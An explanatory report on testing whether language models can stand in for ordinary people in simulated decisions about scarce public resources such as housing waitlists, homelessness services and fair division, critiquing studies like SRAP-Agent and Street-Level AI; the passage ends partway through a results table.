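# Testing whether language models can stand in for average people in simulated decisions about scarce public resources

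## The question and the kinds of allocation decision involved

Researchers sometimes test a public policy on simulated people before it is tried on real ones, and in recent years they have begun using language models for this. Suppose a city is drafting rules for a new subsidised housing waitlist, under which an applicant may refuse one offer but goes to the back of the queue after refusing a second. Some applicants would take the first flat offered, others would hold out for a better building, and a few would stop applying. These proportions determine who gets a flat and how long everyone else waits, but a trial with real applicants would take years. The city's analysts could instead describe the rules and an applicant to a language model, ask what the applicant would do, and repeat this for a few thousand imaginary applicants. The results are informative only if the model chooses roughly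 as people would, and testing that requires comparing its choices with those people have actually made.

Small changes in such rules can change who gets what. *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation* (Arnosti and Shi, 2017) showed that if taking part is almost no burden to applicants, a waitlist that lets them refuse offers without penalty is equivalent to a common lottery. Making participation more burdensome steers flats towards people in greater need but matches tenants to flats somewhat less well. US cities have settled on different rules, and *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design* (Waldinger, 2019) describes the choice among them as a trade-off between tenants' welfare and reaching the most disadvantaged. A simulation that mispredicts tenants' refusals will therefore compare the policies incorrectly.

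A public scarce resource is something a public body hands out when there is too little for everyone who wants it, such as subsidised flats, donor kidneys or nursery places. A claimant wants the resource and makes choices under the allocation rules, and an allocator decides which claimant gets it. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word, and it writes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. The prompt is the text the user gives the model, in this case the waitlist rules, the offer and the question. It may include a persona, which describes the person the model is to play. For example, in *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*, Xia, Horian and colleagues (2026) had models answer survey questions about energy renovation as 1,068 Dutch tenants. One of their personas is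 a tenant who generally supports renovation but fears a higher rent or service charge.

A run is one fresh answer from a model to a given prompt. Runs can differ because the model picks its words at random from a set of probabilities. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, and higher settings make the probabilities more equal. A thousand runs all sample the same model, so they are not equivalent to answers from a thousand people. A model is a stand-in when analysts use its choices in place of a person's. They check the stand-in against a human benchmark, which is the recorded choices of a defined group of people.

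### Four different decisions

Studies of language models and "allocation" lump together people who are doing quite different things.

The tenant in the city's simulation is a claimant choosing under rules. The tenant bears the gain or loss, and the right choice depends on their current rent, their commute, and a guess about the next offer. Economists can observe such choices. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, public housing flats became available at irregular times, so people who applied on different dates faced different waits for the same building. Waldinger, in *Spotlight*, found that applicants were more likely to choose a building when its wait was unusually short. Anyone who accepts an extra year's wait for a preferred building gives up at least a year of rent subsidy, so the building must be worth at least that much to them.

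An allocator choosing among claimants has no personal stake in the outcome. Examples are a housing officer with one flat and two families, or a survey respondent who says which of two patients should receive a kidney. The choice depends on views about need, fairness and time already spent waiting. People have written a lot about these matters, and a model may reproduce their arguments well without showing that it can predict how long a particular tenant would put up with a damp bedroom.

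Much of the human data used to test models comes from another kind of decision, in which a player splits money with a stranger. In the dictator game, one player picks the division and the other has no say. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave language models several dictator games that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had run with people. In one, 52% of the human players chose 400 for each side over an alternative with a larger total. Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from people across the games, although the original paper was almost certainly in their training text. Llama-3-70B tended to choose selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek tended to choose the largest total. The game is convenient because it is short and its payoffs are plain, but it leaves out the queue, the future offers and the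 player's current flat.

In the remaining kind of decision, a claimant reports preferences to a matching system. For example, parents rank daycares, and an algorithm assigns places using the rankings and the families' priority scores. Parents may not report their true preferences. *Strategic Waiting in Centralized Matching*, a 2023 analysis of daycare assignment, documents applicants who leave safe options off their lists, which can be a deliberate attempt to end up on the waitlist. This helps them only if time on the waitlist improves their chance of a place at the daycare they prefer. A model standing in for these parents has to misreport about as often as they do, so it fails if it always ranks honestly or always works out the best strategy. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) concerns language models acting as claimants in matching systems.

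A model could do well at one of these decisions and badly at another, since each draws on different knowledge and motives. Evidence from money games suggests that this can happen even with similar tasks. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioural science tests, measures how far models' predictions fall from how people play. Among Qwen3-4B, Llama3.3-70B, HY3, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.2, HY3 has the smallest error in the dictator game (10.1) but the largest in the public-goods game (42.9), where players decide how much to pay into a common pot.

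Models can also resemble people in the first round of a game but not in the last. People in repeated public-goods games tend to contribute less as the rounds go by. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), models resembled people at the start of such a game, but of the eleven with complete results, seven ended by contributing more than at the start, three ended exactly where they began, and one declined. This is a concern for anyone simulating a waitlist, where a claimant may face several offers over several years.

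Success in one kind of game sometimes carries over to another. Horton and colleagues told some simulated players to care only about the total payoff, others only about fairness, and others only about their own payoff. They then mixed the three types in the proportions that best matched people's choices in the one-stage dictator games. In two-stage games not used in the fitting, the mixtures had a mean squared error of 0.094, against 0.182 for models without a persona. This is evidence of transfer, but finding the proportions required human data, and the two sets of games plausibly involve the same few motives, so they have much more in common than a money game and a housing queue do.

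### Three meanings of "average person"

Even for a given decision, "the model chooses like an average person" can mean three things. Suppose that under the city's new rule, 70 of every 100 tenants accept the flat they are offered and 30 refuse it and wait.

The most common choice is to accept. If acceptance counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the mean choice is 0.7, which describes the group but is not a choice any tenant can make. Similarly, if half the players give a stranger nothing and half give 50, the mean gift is 25, though nobody gave 25. A random member of the population has a 70% probability of accepting.

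If a model accepts in all of 1,000 runs, it reproduces the most common choice but is useless as a random member of the population, because the simulation contains none of the refusals that the rule exists to handle. If each offer has a 70% chance of acceptance, filling 700 flats takes about 1,000 offers, but the simulated city fills them with 700 and sends no one to the back of the queue. A model that refuses in 30% of runs can still be wrong about which tenants refuse. Waldinger found that Cambridge applicants differ in their overall need for assistance as well as in where they want to live. Much of what the city needs to know is whether the people who hold out are the ones with somewhere tolerable to stay.

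Some ways of scoring a model favour the one that always accepts. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, use a test that draws one answer from the model and one from a person, and gives the model a win if its answer is the more common one among people. In the 70/30 case, the model that always accepts wins whenever the person drawn is a refuser, which is 30% of the time. A second randomly drawn tenant in the model's place would win 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), so the test scores the model above a real tenant. Saxena and colleagues point out this flaw, and several of the language models they tested on economic games outscored people in this way.

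Counting matches with individuals has a similar defect. The model that always accepts agrees with a randomly drawn tenant 70% of the time, while a model that accepts in 70% of runs, and so mirrors the population, agrees only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). In the Dutch renovation survey, Xia and colleagues' models gave exactly the tenant's own answer on a five-point scale between 25% and 37% of the time, depending on the model, the prompt and any further training. But 36% of the tenants' answers were "neutral", so answering "neutral" every time would have come within about a percentage point of the best result.

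Language models can give much less varied answers than the people they are meant to represent. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a shop was being fair when it raised the price of snow shovels after a storm, using six political personas and four price rises, with 100 runs of each combination at a temperature of 1. In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 runs gave the same answer. A hundred real conservatives would be very unlikely to agree so completely. Horton and colleagues also describe why models should, in principle, behave like random members of the population. A model trained on millions of people reporting random numbers between 0 and 1 would return numbers across that range, not the average of 0.5 each time. One likely reason that actual models vary less is the training that comes after text prediction, in which developers push a model towards answers that human raters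 like. There is no obvious reason for that training to preserve the share of people who would have answered differently.

Newer models are not necessarily better stand-ins for people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) groups earlier research on models as players into two themes: that models look human in aggregate, and that they become more deterministic as they become more capable. Both can be true because a model's choices can fall near the centre of human behaviour while barely varying between runs.

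The effect on a policy simulation is easiest to see when the terms of a choice change gradually. Saxena and colleagues replayed a field experiment in which applicants for call-centre work chose between a standard office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home, as the pay gap between the two varied. People's choices shifted gradually with the pay gap, while the language models tended to switch all at once. If the city used such a model to simulate responses to years of waiting instead of dollars an hour, the model would predict that a longer queue makes no difference up to some point and then drives everybody away.

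### Standing in for people and making the allocation

Whether a model can stand in for people in a simulation is a separate question from whether a public body should let a model allocate the resource, though the experiments can look alike. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models distribute tasks, which represent work opportunities, among 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. Each model's score was the equality of its distribution multiplied by the return on its costs. Most of the models favoured efficiency and produced severe inequality. The best scored 30.13, below the 36.46 scored by a simple rule that gave each task to whichever recipient had received the fewest.

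That score measures how well a model allocates by a standard that Shi and colleagues chose, without comparing its decisions with people's. A model could therefore rank first while deciding nothing like a housing officer. Conversely, an accurate simulation of real officers' decisions has to reproduce their inconsistencies and prejudices, which would make the model a poor replacement for them.

### Where the idea came from

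Horton proposed using language models as simulated economic subjects in 2023, when he circulated the first draft of the paper, with experiments on the now-retired GPT-3. Economists had long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues fixed goals rationally. They give this person a budget and some information and deduce what the person would do. Horton's *Homo silicus* is a language model that researchers give the same kinds of things in a prompt, so that they can observe what it does. The argument that this could be useful is that the model's training text contains countless examples of people bargaining, complaining about prices and explaining their decisions, along with most of published social science.

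Horton and colleagues claim less for the method than many of its users do. They treat it like economic theory, as a cheap way to explore ideas and pilot an experiment before paying for human subjects, and they say that findings about people still need to be confirmed with people. They expect it to work best where the mechanism fits into clear instructions, the subject is well covered in digital text, and related human data exist for checking. A city's housing waitlist is easy to describe in clear instructions, but it is doubtful that digital text covers the subject well, because tenants seldom write down why they turned down a flat.

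Later researchers moved from simulating generic subjects towards simulating particular people. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) describes agents built to reproduce the attitudes of more than 1,000 real individuals in social science surveys. Other researchers moved from single questions to whole policies, including those who simulated a public housing waitlist with GPT-3.5 as the average person.

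## The public housing study that used GPT-3.5 as an average person

Ji, Li and colleagues (2024) claim in *SRAP-Agent* that GPT-3.5 chooses much as an average person would when public resources are scarce. They needed a language model to play the applicants in a simulated public housing waitlist. They compared answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4, with people's answers, and chose GPT-3.5 because they judged GPT-4 to be shrewder than ordinary applicants.

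*SRAP-Agent* argues for using language models by pointing to the weaknesses of older methods. Theorists who study allocation tend to assume that everyone has complete information and acts rationally, and empirical researchers have little data to work with. Real applicants hear rumours, misjudge their chances and sometimes mislead one another. A language model can play someone who does these things without the researcher having to write an equation for each. Ji (2024), on a web page about *SRAP-Agent*, presents it as a way for decision-makers to test and refine their allocation strategies in a virtual environment.

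### The simulated tenants

The simulation has 51 tenants and 28 homes, so at least 23 tenants must go without. Governments keep records of real applicants private, so Ji and colleagues could not easily get them. Instead, they matched the homes' rents and sizes to public government figures and based the tenants' ages, incomes and occupations on demographic statistics. A language model then added details that the statistics lack, such as a liking for balconies or a dislike of noise. The personas combine fairly realistic incomes with invented tastes, which matters for a waitlist because tastes strongly influence who turns a flat down.

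A tenant chooses a community, then a type of home, then a particular home. Types are defined by features such as rent, floor area or the direction the home faces. The prompt contains the persona, the number of chances the tenant has left and the options. Ji and colleagues have the model write a thought and then an action, so each choice comes with a rationale. After the tenant picks a home, the program reveals details that the listing left out, as a viewing would, and the tenant can pass these on to others.

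Tenants communicate through a public blog and private messages. Before writing a message, the model plans whether the tenant will tell the truth and whether to trust the other person. In one example, a tenant called James sees Emma as a competitor, suspects that she is criticizing a house to put him off it, and decides not to mention that house in his reply. Another tenant, Max, recommends a community he does not want so that his acquaintances will look there. Cooperation is more common than deception, and most tenants are more like Sarah, who says openly what she needs and asks her friends for advice. The model sorts what each tenant hears into trustworthy and suspicious information, and only the trustworthy part goes into the prompt when the tenant chooses a home.

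The model also helps to decide how well a policy has worked. For each tenant i, satisfaction with the home they end up with is

U_i = W_i · O_i + S_i

where O_i is a set of scores for the home's features, taken from a fixed table, W_i is the weight the simulated tenant gives each feature, and S_i is the simulated tenant's own rating of the home. Adding up U_i over all tenants gives the social welfare of the policy. Two of the three ingredients therefore come from the language model. Ji and colleagues note that poorer simulated tenants put more weight on price than the others do. This is what one would expect, but it is a check on the direction of an effect and leaves open whether real tenants would give similar weights. A model that chose homes exactly as people do could still misjudge how happy people would be in them.

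### The ratings, the t-tests and John's four flats

To choose between the two models, Ji and colleagues collected answers from people and from both models. A separate group of human annotators compared a human answer with a model's answer and said which was more rational. They could also say that both answers were rational or that neither was.

| Annotators' judgement | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
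| Human answer more rational | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Model's answer more rational | 30.2% | 49.1% |
| Both rational | 36.3% | 21.1% |
| Neither rational | 7.0% | 9.3% |

Annotators preferred GPT-4's answer to the human one more than twice as often as the reverse, a result Ji and colleagues report as statistically significant. GPT-4 won 70% of the comparisons that had a winner, while GPT-3.5 was nearly level with people at 53%. Ji and colleagues describe the GPT-3.5 result as a majority view that people and the model are similarly rational. That is a generous reading, because annotators called both answers rational in only 36.3% of the GPT-3.5 comparisons and preferred one of the two in 56.8%.

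The reliability of the near-tie between GPT-3.5 and people depends on the number of ratings, but the preprint, posted in October 2024, does not give the number of people who answered or the number of annotators. With 100 independent ratings of GPT-3.5, its lead of 3.6 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from 11 points in people's favour to 18 in the model's. With 1,000 ratings, the margin would shrink to about 5 points. Several ratings from the same annotator are not independent, so the real margin is wider than these estimates. GPT-4's lead of 28.5 points is large enough to show up clearly with only a few dozen ratings. Ji and colleagues published software and data archives alongside the final version of the paper, which may contain the missing counts.

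Ji and colleagues also compared the decisions themselves, using a standard test called a t-test. It produces a p-value, which is low when the gap between two averages would be surprising if there were no real difference. The p-value was 0.904 for GPT-3.5 against people and 0.043 for GPT-4 against people. They took any value above 0.05 as a sign that two sets of decisions were consistent, and concluded that GPT-3.5 was the more suitable model. However, a high p-value can also come from having too few answers to detect a difference.

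This test is closer than the ratings to what a policy simulation needs, but it compares averages, so each decision must be a number. Comparing acceptance rates is useful, though it cannot show whether the right tenants are accepting. If the number is a home's position on a list, the average means very little, because people who split evenly between homes 1 and 3 have the same average as a model that always takes home 2.

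The two p-values are also weaker evidence for preferring GPT-3.5 than they look. Neither test compares the models with each other, and GPT-4's p-value of 0.043 is only just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Slightly different answers from the same people could have raised it above that threshold.

Ji and colleagues illustrate how the models differ with an example in which both play John, a 50-year-old married man with one child who likes modern, high-tech flats. Four homes are available, and John has two more chances to choose. GPT-3.5 writes that the homes are within his budget, have lifts and are an acceptable size, and concludes that all four are good choices. GPT-4 writes that the rents are far below his limit of 2,500 yuan and lower than he expected to pay, but that the homes seem to lack a separate kitchen, the descriptions mention no high-tech features and there may not be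 a gym nearby. Since John has two more chances, it leans towards waiting for something better.

Ji and colleagues think GPT-4's answer shows a kind of strategic thinking that sets it apart from people. They say that human and GPT-3.5 answers tend to stick to immediate concerns such as the budget and personal preferences, while GPT-4's answers also include ways to use the rules, ask for help and reduce risk. They call GPT-3.5 "nearly equivalently smart as humans" and say GPT-4 would be suitable for simulating more intelligent participants.

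John's case gives limited support to this. GPT-3.5's answer, as printed, praises all four flats without picking one, so it is hard to say what the simulated John would do next. Waiting is also not obviously the better decision, since that depends on how long the next offer will take, how good it is likely to be, and what John is putting up with in the meantime. A 50-year-old with a child could be making a mistake if he turns down four cheap flats partly because nobody mentioned a gym. Holding out for a better home is also normal, as it was among Waldinger's applicants in Cambridge. A simulation needs to reproduce how often people in John's position wait, which can't be judged from a single pair of answers.

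### From equal rationality to equal choices

The annotators judged whether answers were rational, but Ji and colleagues used those judgements to assess whether GPT-3.5 decides as people do. Two answers can both be rational and still be different choices. Suppose a person playing John takes the cheapest flat to save for his child's education, and the model takes the largest because the family needs space. An annotator could reasonably call both rational, and the pair would count towards the 36.3% that Ji and colleagues read as similarity.

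It could happen with every pair. If 70 of every 100 people accepted a flat and a model always refused, but both gave equally sensible reasons, annotators might split evenly between the two. A city that relied on the ratings would then simulate a waitlist on which nobody accepts a flat.

The opposite error is also possible, with the same choice counted as evidence that GPT-4 is unlike people. A person and GPT-4 might both decide to wait, with the person writing "I'd hold on for a better one" and GPT-4 writing a paragraph about kitchens, budgets and remaining chances. An annotator might well find the longer answer more rational. Some of GPT-4's lead could therefore come from the quality of its explanations, and the published percentages do not separate that from differences in the choices themselves.

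Ratings of a model's rationality are not enough to infer its choices, because two equally rational tenants can disagree about noise, commuting, debt or living near their parents, and these disagreements determine most of who takes which flat. A model as rational as the average applicant would presumably choose about as the applicant does if it also shared the applicant's information and tastes. Ji and colleagues may have had roughly this in mind, and it is reasonable to worry about rationality, since a simulated population of expert strategists would be a poor guide to a real waitlist. They deserve credit for choosing a model by its resemblance to people rather than simply using the most capable one.

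The simulation's outcomes depend on the system built around the model as well as on the model's individual answers. When Ji and colleagues removed the tenants' memory, the average wait rose from 1.88 rounds to 2.94, and the number of pairs in which the larger family got the smaller home rose from 193.5 to 342 (the figures are averages over repeated simulations). In a separate comparison, whether tenants could gather information from one another made little difference, with an average wait of 4.00 rounds when they could not and 4.20 when they could. The design of the memory can therefore greatly change who gets what, and comparing individual answers with people's does not establish which version of the memory is more humanlike.

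### Why it was not a Turing test

Ji and colleagues call their rating exercise a Turing test. In the usual form of that test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. The study's annotators did not do this. The labels they chose from name the human answer and the model's answer, which suggests that the annotators may have known which was which. If so, their opinions of machines could have affected the ratings.

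The difference matters because the two kinds of test rank the models in opposite orders. Ji and colleagues cite *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) as an example of the method. In that study, people online talked with a hidden partner and judged whether it was human. GPT-4 was much more humanlike than GPT-3.5 by this measure. With its best prompt, GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games, while GPT-3.5 passed in 20%, slightly below the 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Real people passed in 66%.

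That result does not show that GPT-4 would make the better simulated tenant. The judges in Jones and Bergen's study relied mainly on linguistic style, which accounted for 35% of their reasons, and on social and emotional traits, at 27%. A model can chat in a convincingly human way and still make unusual decisions about housing. But the result does show that GPT-3.5 was bad at passing for a person, which undermines any idea that this ability qualified it for the simulation.

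Asking the annotators to identify the human answer would not have solved the problem either, because they could only read the answers and not ask questions of their own. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested people in a similar position, who read transcripts of finished Turing tests and judged whether the participant was a person or an AI. Overall, they did worse than chance.

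More recent models can do better than people at seeming human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a three-way version of the test, in which each judge talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. They would have picked a machine indistinguishable from people about half the time, so GPT-4.5 must have matched their picture of a human better than the humans did. A simulated tenant could likewise behave as annotators imagine tenants do, rather than as actual tenants do.

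### The experiment that needed GPT-4 after all

After choosing GPT-3.5, Ji and colleagues went back to GPT-4 for one part of their work, which simulated a problem in Shanghai. Public rental housing there offered stable, spacious and furnished homes, but at only about 10% below the market price. Many migrant workers would not pay that much and could afford only shared rentals or homes in the cheap, crowded neighbourhoods known as urban villages. Ji and colleagues created homes of different quality levels and looked at how tenants weighed quality against rent. They used GPT-4 to play the tenants because GPT-3.5 was insensitive to information about the housing environment.

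This is a problem for the claim about the average person. Real tenants care about the condition of a home and its surroundings, and the Shanghai example is about how much they will pay for them. A model that hardly responds to this information will mispredict their choices, even if its answers seem rational. Ji and colleagues did not reject GPT-3.5 on these grounds after the rating exercise, which is understandable, because an answer that focuses on rent and size can look sensible to someone who is asked only whether it is rational.

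The switch also means that the validation results count against the model used in this experiment. Ji and colleagues used GPT-4 to represent migrant workers on tight budgets, although they had found it less like people than GPT-3.5 in both the ratings and the t-test. There may be no contradiction, because GPT-4 could be too strategic about waiting and still respond realistically to a home's quality. But that would have to be tested separately, with people choosing between homes of different quality, and it means that "GPT-3.5 is like the average person" can hold at most for some features of a housing decision.

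It also makes the experiments harder to compare. If tenants in the quality experiment turn down more homes than tenants elsewhere in the study, the cause could be the homes or GPT-4's greater tendency to wait. Running both models on both sets of homes would separate these explanations.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They did not train or fine-tune the models for simulating policies, relying instead on prompts and the modules around the model, and they warn that results may vary between language models. They also accept that their measures of satisfaction and fairness are hand-made, and that experiments with real people would assess a policy more reliably. Such experiments would have cost too much, given the number and scale of the policies they wanted to compare. Cost is a fair reason to explore policies by simulation, but a weaker reason to skip a small validation exercise,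 because asking a few hundred people which of four flats they would take, and whether they would rather wait, costs far less than trying out housing policies on a city.

### Whether anyone can repeat the test

No one seems to have published a replication of the comparison between GPT-3.5 and people. Later work has studied related problems. *Street-Level AI*, for instance, uses real data on people who need homelessness services to test how well language models' judgements agree with those of people and with official vulnerability scores. The model in that study allocates services, so even close agreement would not show whether GPT-3.5 accepts and refuses flats as tenants do.

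An exact replication is no longer practical because Ji and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, that is no longer available. According to a table that a user posted in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI shut this version down on 13 September 2024, about a month before the preprint appeared. Microsoft kept offering its own copy to customers after that, and in October 2024 it planned to retire the model on 27 January 2025.

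Later versions of GPT-3.5 would have been imperfect substitutes because they could have answered the same prompts differently, and they have now been shut down too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and 23 October 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. OpenAI shut down the two original versions of GPT-4 in March and October of the same year. It defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through its standard developer interface, but says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

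Researchers can also be switched to a different model without noticing. Microsoft announced that, from 13 November 2024, it would begin automatically moving customers who had chosen to receive updates from version 0301 to version 0125. Someone who repeated the experiment that winter could have tested version 0125 while believing it was the model Ji and colleagues used. Researchers can detect such a switch by recording the exact version with every run, and they should also save the answers so that a record remains after the shutdown.

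If the archived data contain the human and model answers in their original pairs, anyone could redo the most important part of the comparison without access to GPT-3.5. They could count how often the person and the model picked the same home, how often each chose to wait, and whether they disagreed more about some kinds of tenant than others. A new experiment with a current model would also be useful, but it would be evidence about that model, and a city would need that evidence before using the model to represent its tenants.

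## Choosing the human benchmark and matching the task

Before the city's analysts can test their model, they have to decide whose choices to compare with the model's. The best comparison group is the people the model will stand in for, either applicants for similar housing or housing officers. Both groups are hard to recruit, and their records are often private, so researchers tend to settle for members of the public or students.

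A public sample is quick and cheap to collect, and it suits questions about public opinion, such as who most deserves a flat. It is a weaker guide to how people choose when they are affected themselves. Johnson and Zhang (2025) focused on parents in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, a study of attitudes to ways of allocating scarce school resources, including lotteries, algorithms and professional judgement. Parents are the right people to ask about schools, but a simulation of school applications would also need data on how they rank schools, not just their opinions of lotteries.

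Even students at the same university can disagree about how to divide goods. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, had 267 students in Bonn divide goods among imaginary people. In one problem, the two most popular answers were a perfectly equal division and a slightly unequal one in which nobody would want to swap with anyone else. Of the students who gave one of these two answers, 68% of the law students chose the unequal division, compared with 46% of the economics students. A model that matched the economics students exactly would be 22 percentage points off for the law students.

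The researcher also has to choose between records of real decisions and answers to hypothetical questions. Records show what people did when their decisions had real consequences, but they rarely contain everything the people knew. A caseworker who has met a family may have noticed things that aren't on the form, and a model that sees only the form could disagree with the caseworker for that reason alone. In a survey, the researcher can give people and the model the same facts, but the answers have no real consequences.

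How much the lack of payment matters depends on whose role the model is playing. Herreiner and Puppe argue that it is less of a problem in their study because most of their questions put students in the role of an impartial arbiter, who would gain nothing from the division. That defence works for simulated allocators but not for claimants. A tenant who says they would wait two more years for a better flat might not do so if it meant staying in a damp one. A model that matches hypothetical answers has only been shown to predict what tenants say they would do. The analysts could check whether tenants act as they say by comparing the survey's refusal rate with the rate on the city's existing waitlist.

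### The same question with different benchmarks

Research on homelessness services shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. In *Just Resource Allocation?* (2022), Kube, Das and colleagues recruited 458 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant played a caseworker with one place in transitional housing, which provides a longer stay and more support than an emergency shelter. For each of ten pairs of households, they chose which household should get the place, knowing that the other would go to the shelter.

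Each pair set two ideas of fairness against each other. A vulnerability-oriented choice favours the household more likely to become homeless again if it gets only a shelter bed. An outcome-oriented choice favours the household more likely to stay housed after receiving the better service. Some participants saw only facts such as income, family size and disability. Others also saw a computer's prediction of each household's risk (low, medium or high) of needing help again within two years.

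When participants saw only the facts, they were inconsistent and made on average about four outcome-oriented choices out of ten. In a separate task that showed only predictions, the 179 people who had no instructions about what to prioritise mostly fell into two groups: 94 consistently favoured better outcomes and 67 consistently favoured the more vulnerable household, while 18 did neither. An "average participant" who divided the places evenly between the two principles would resemble very few of these people.

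In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues gave the same ten pairs to eight language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model answered every pair ten times in each version of the task. When given only the household facts, a model tended to repeat its answer to a given pair but switched between the two principles from one pair to the next, much as people did. When given only predictions, each model followed one principle consistently. When given both, nearly all the models moved towards the principle they had followed with predictions alone, as people did. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models were not very different from laypeople.

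The models resembled people less closely in which principle they followed. With predictions alone, GPT-3.5 was the only vulnerability-oriented model, making outcome-oriented choices 6% of the time. The models answered each prompt afresh, so the closest human comparison is with participants who had not seen any predictions earlier in the survey. Of the 35 such participants whom Kube and colleagues could classify, 23 were vulnerability-oriented and 12 were outcome-oriented. Among those who had already seen predictions, 44 were vulnerability-oriented and 82 were outcome-oriented. Most of the models therefore matched the minority of the most comparable participants, although 35 people is a small group.

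Pokharel and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of earlier exposure by having the models predict each household's outcome before choosing, but this made little difference. All of the human participants had also begun by making predictions, and the shift occurred among those who then saw the computer's predictions. The models' version of the task left out this second step, which seems to have changed people's minds.

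The ten pairs are also unusual. When Kube and colleagues drew pairs of households at random from the original data and sorted their risks into the same three levels, the two principles favoured different households in only 1.5% of pairs. The ten are useful for telling the principles apart, but they provide little evidence of whether a model would agree with people on ordinary cases.

### Real households and official scores

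For their other experiment, Pokharel and colleagues used confidential intake questionnaires that homelessness services in St. Louis had collected between 2021 and 2024. The questionnaires covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The answers could not leave a secure computer, so the researchers used two small models they could run there, Llama-3-8B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. A model compared two households at a time, for about 40% of all possible pairs, and an algorithm turned the results into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the process to check whether it produced the same ranking.

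They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when a household's place in one ranking gives no clue to its place in the other. For n households with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a household's positions in the two rankings. Suppose a model ranks five households in the order A, B, C, D, E, and on a second attempt ranks them C, D, A, B, E. Four households have moved by two places, so Σd² is 16 and ρ is 1 − 96/120, or 0.2. If there are two places to give out, the first ranking gives them to A and B, and the second gives them to C and D.

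Several of the real results were about this bad. Llama's two rankings had a correlation of 0.25 for single adults, 0.13 for families and 0.20 for young people. DeepSeek's figures were 0.48, 0.28 and 0.03. Some of the variation may have arisen because each ranking used a different random selection of pairs. But each single adult was compared with about 130 others, so if a model's judgments of who was most vulnerable were stable, its two rankings should have been similar.

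The models' rankings also did not closely match the two official scores used in St. Louis, with correlations ranging from −0.20 to 0.22. One of these scores, the VI-SPDAT, gives points for answers about topics such as health, income and time spent homeless. More than a thousand North American communities have used it.

Caseworkers may depart from the official scoring formula, so Pokharel and colleagues also checked whether each ranking predicted who received intensive housing support. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen household that received support ranks above one that did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT reached 0.69, Llama 0.62 in both attempts, and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, every ranking scored between 0.51 and 0.57, including those based on the official scores.

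This is poor evidence that the models could replace caseworkers, but it does not show much about how closely they resemble caseworkers. Who gets housing depends partly on what happens to be vacant that week, which no ranking of households can predict. A better benchmark would be caseworkers' choices between pairs of households, made from the same questionnaires the model is given. How often caseworkers agree with one another would also show how much agreement to expect from a model.

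The two experiments cannot show that language models resemble laypeople but not experts, because they differed in the models used and the information provided as well as in the benchmark. The lay comparison included large commercial models, while the comparison with official scores and real decisions used only two small ones. The ten pairs came with a short table of facts, whereas the intake questionnaires had between 25 and 54 questions. The ten pairs are public, so anyone could give them to the two small models. If those models also resembled laypeople, their poor results on the real records would be harder to attribute to their size.

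### Dividing goods fairly

The form of the answer can change the result even when the human benchmark stays the same. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models the ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to students in Bonn. Each problem lists what several goods are worth to two or three people, and the task is to find the fairest division. Goods cannot be split but can be thrown away.

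Hosseini and Khanna also made up a simple example that separates the main ideas of fairness. Person 1 values goods A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and Person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Value to each | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 35 and 35 | Equitability |
| A | B | 45 and 40 | Envy-freeness |
| A | B and C | 45 and 65 | Maximin |
| A and C | B | 80 and 40 | Largest total |

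A division is equitable if it makes the gap between the best-off and worst-off person as small as possible. Here the gap is zero, though good B is wasted. A division is envy-free if nobody values another person's goods more than their own. In the second row, Person 1 values their own goods at 45 and Person 2's at 20, while Person 2 values their own at 40 and Person 1's at 35. The equitable division is not envy-free because Person 1 would rather have A than C. A maximin division makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. In the third row that person has goods worth 45, the most any division allows, but Person 1 would prefer B and C, which are worth 55 to them.

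The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama3-70b, and each answered every problem 100 times. The table shows how often people's and models' divisions met each standard across the ten problems. The percentages in a row can add up to more than 100 because one division may meet several standards.

| | Equitable | Envy-free | Maximin | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 12.4% |
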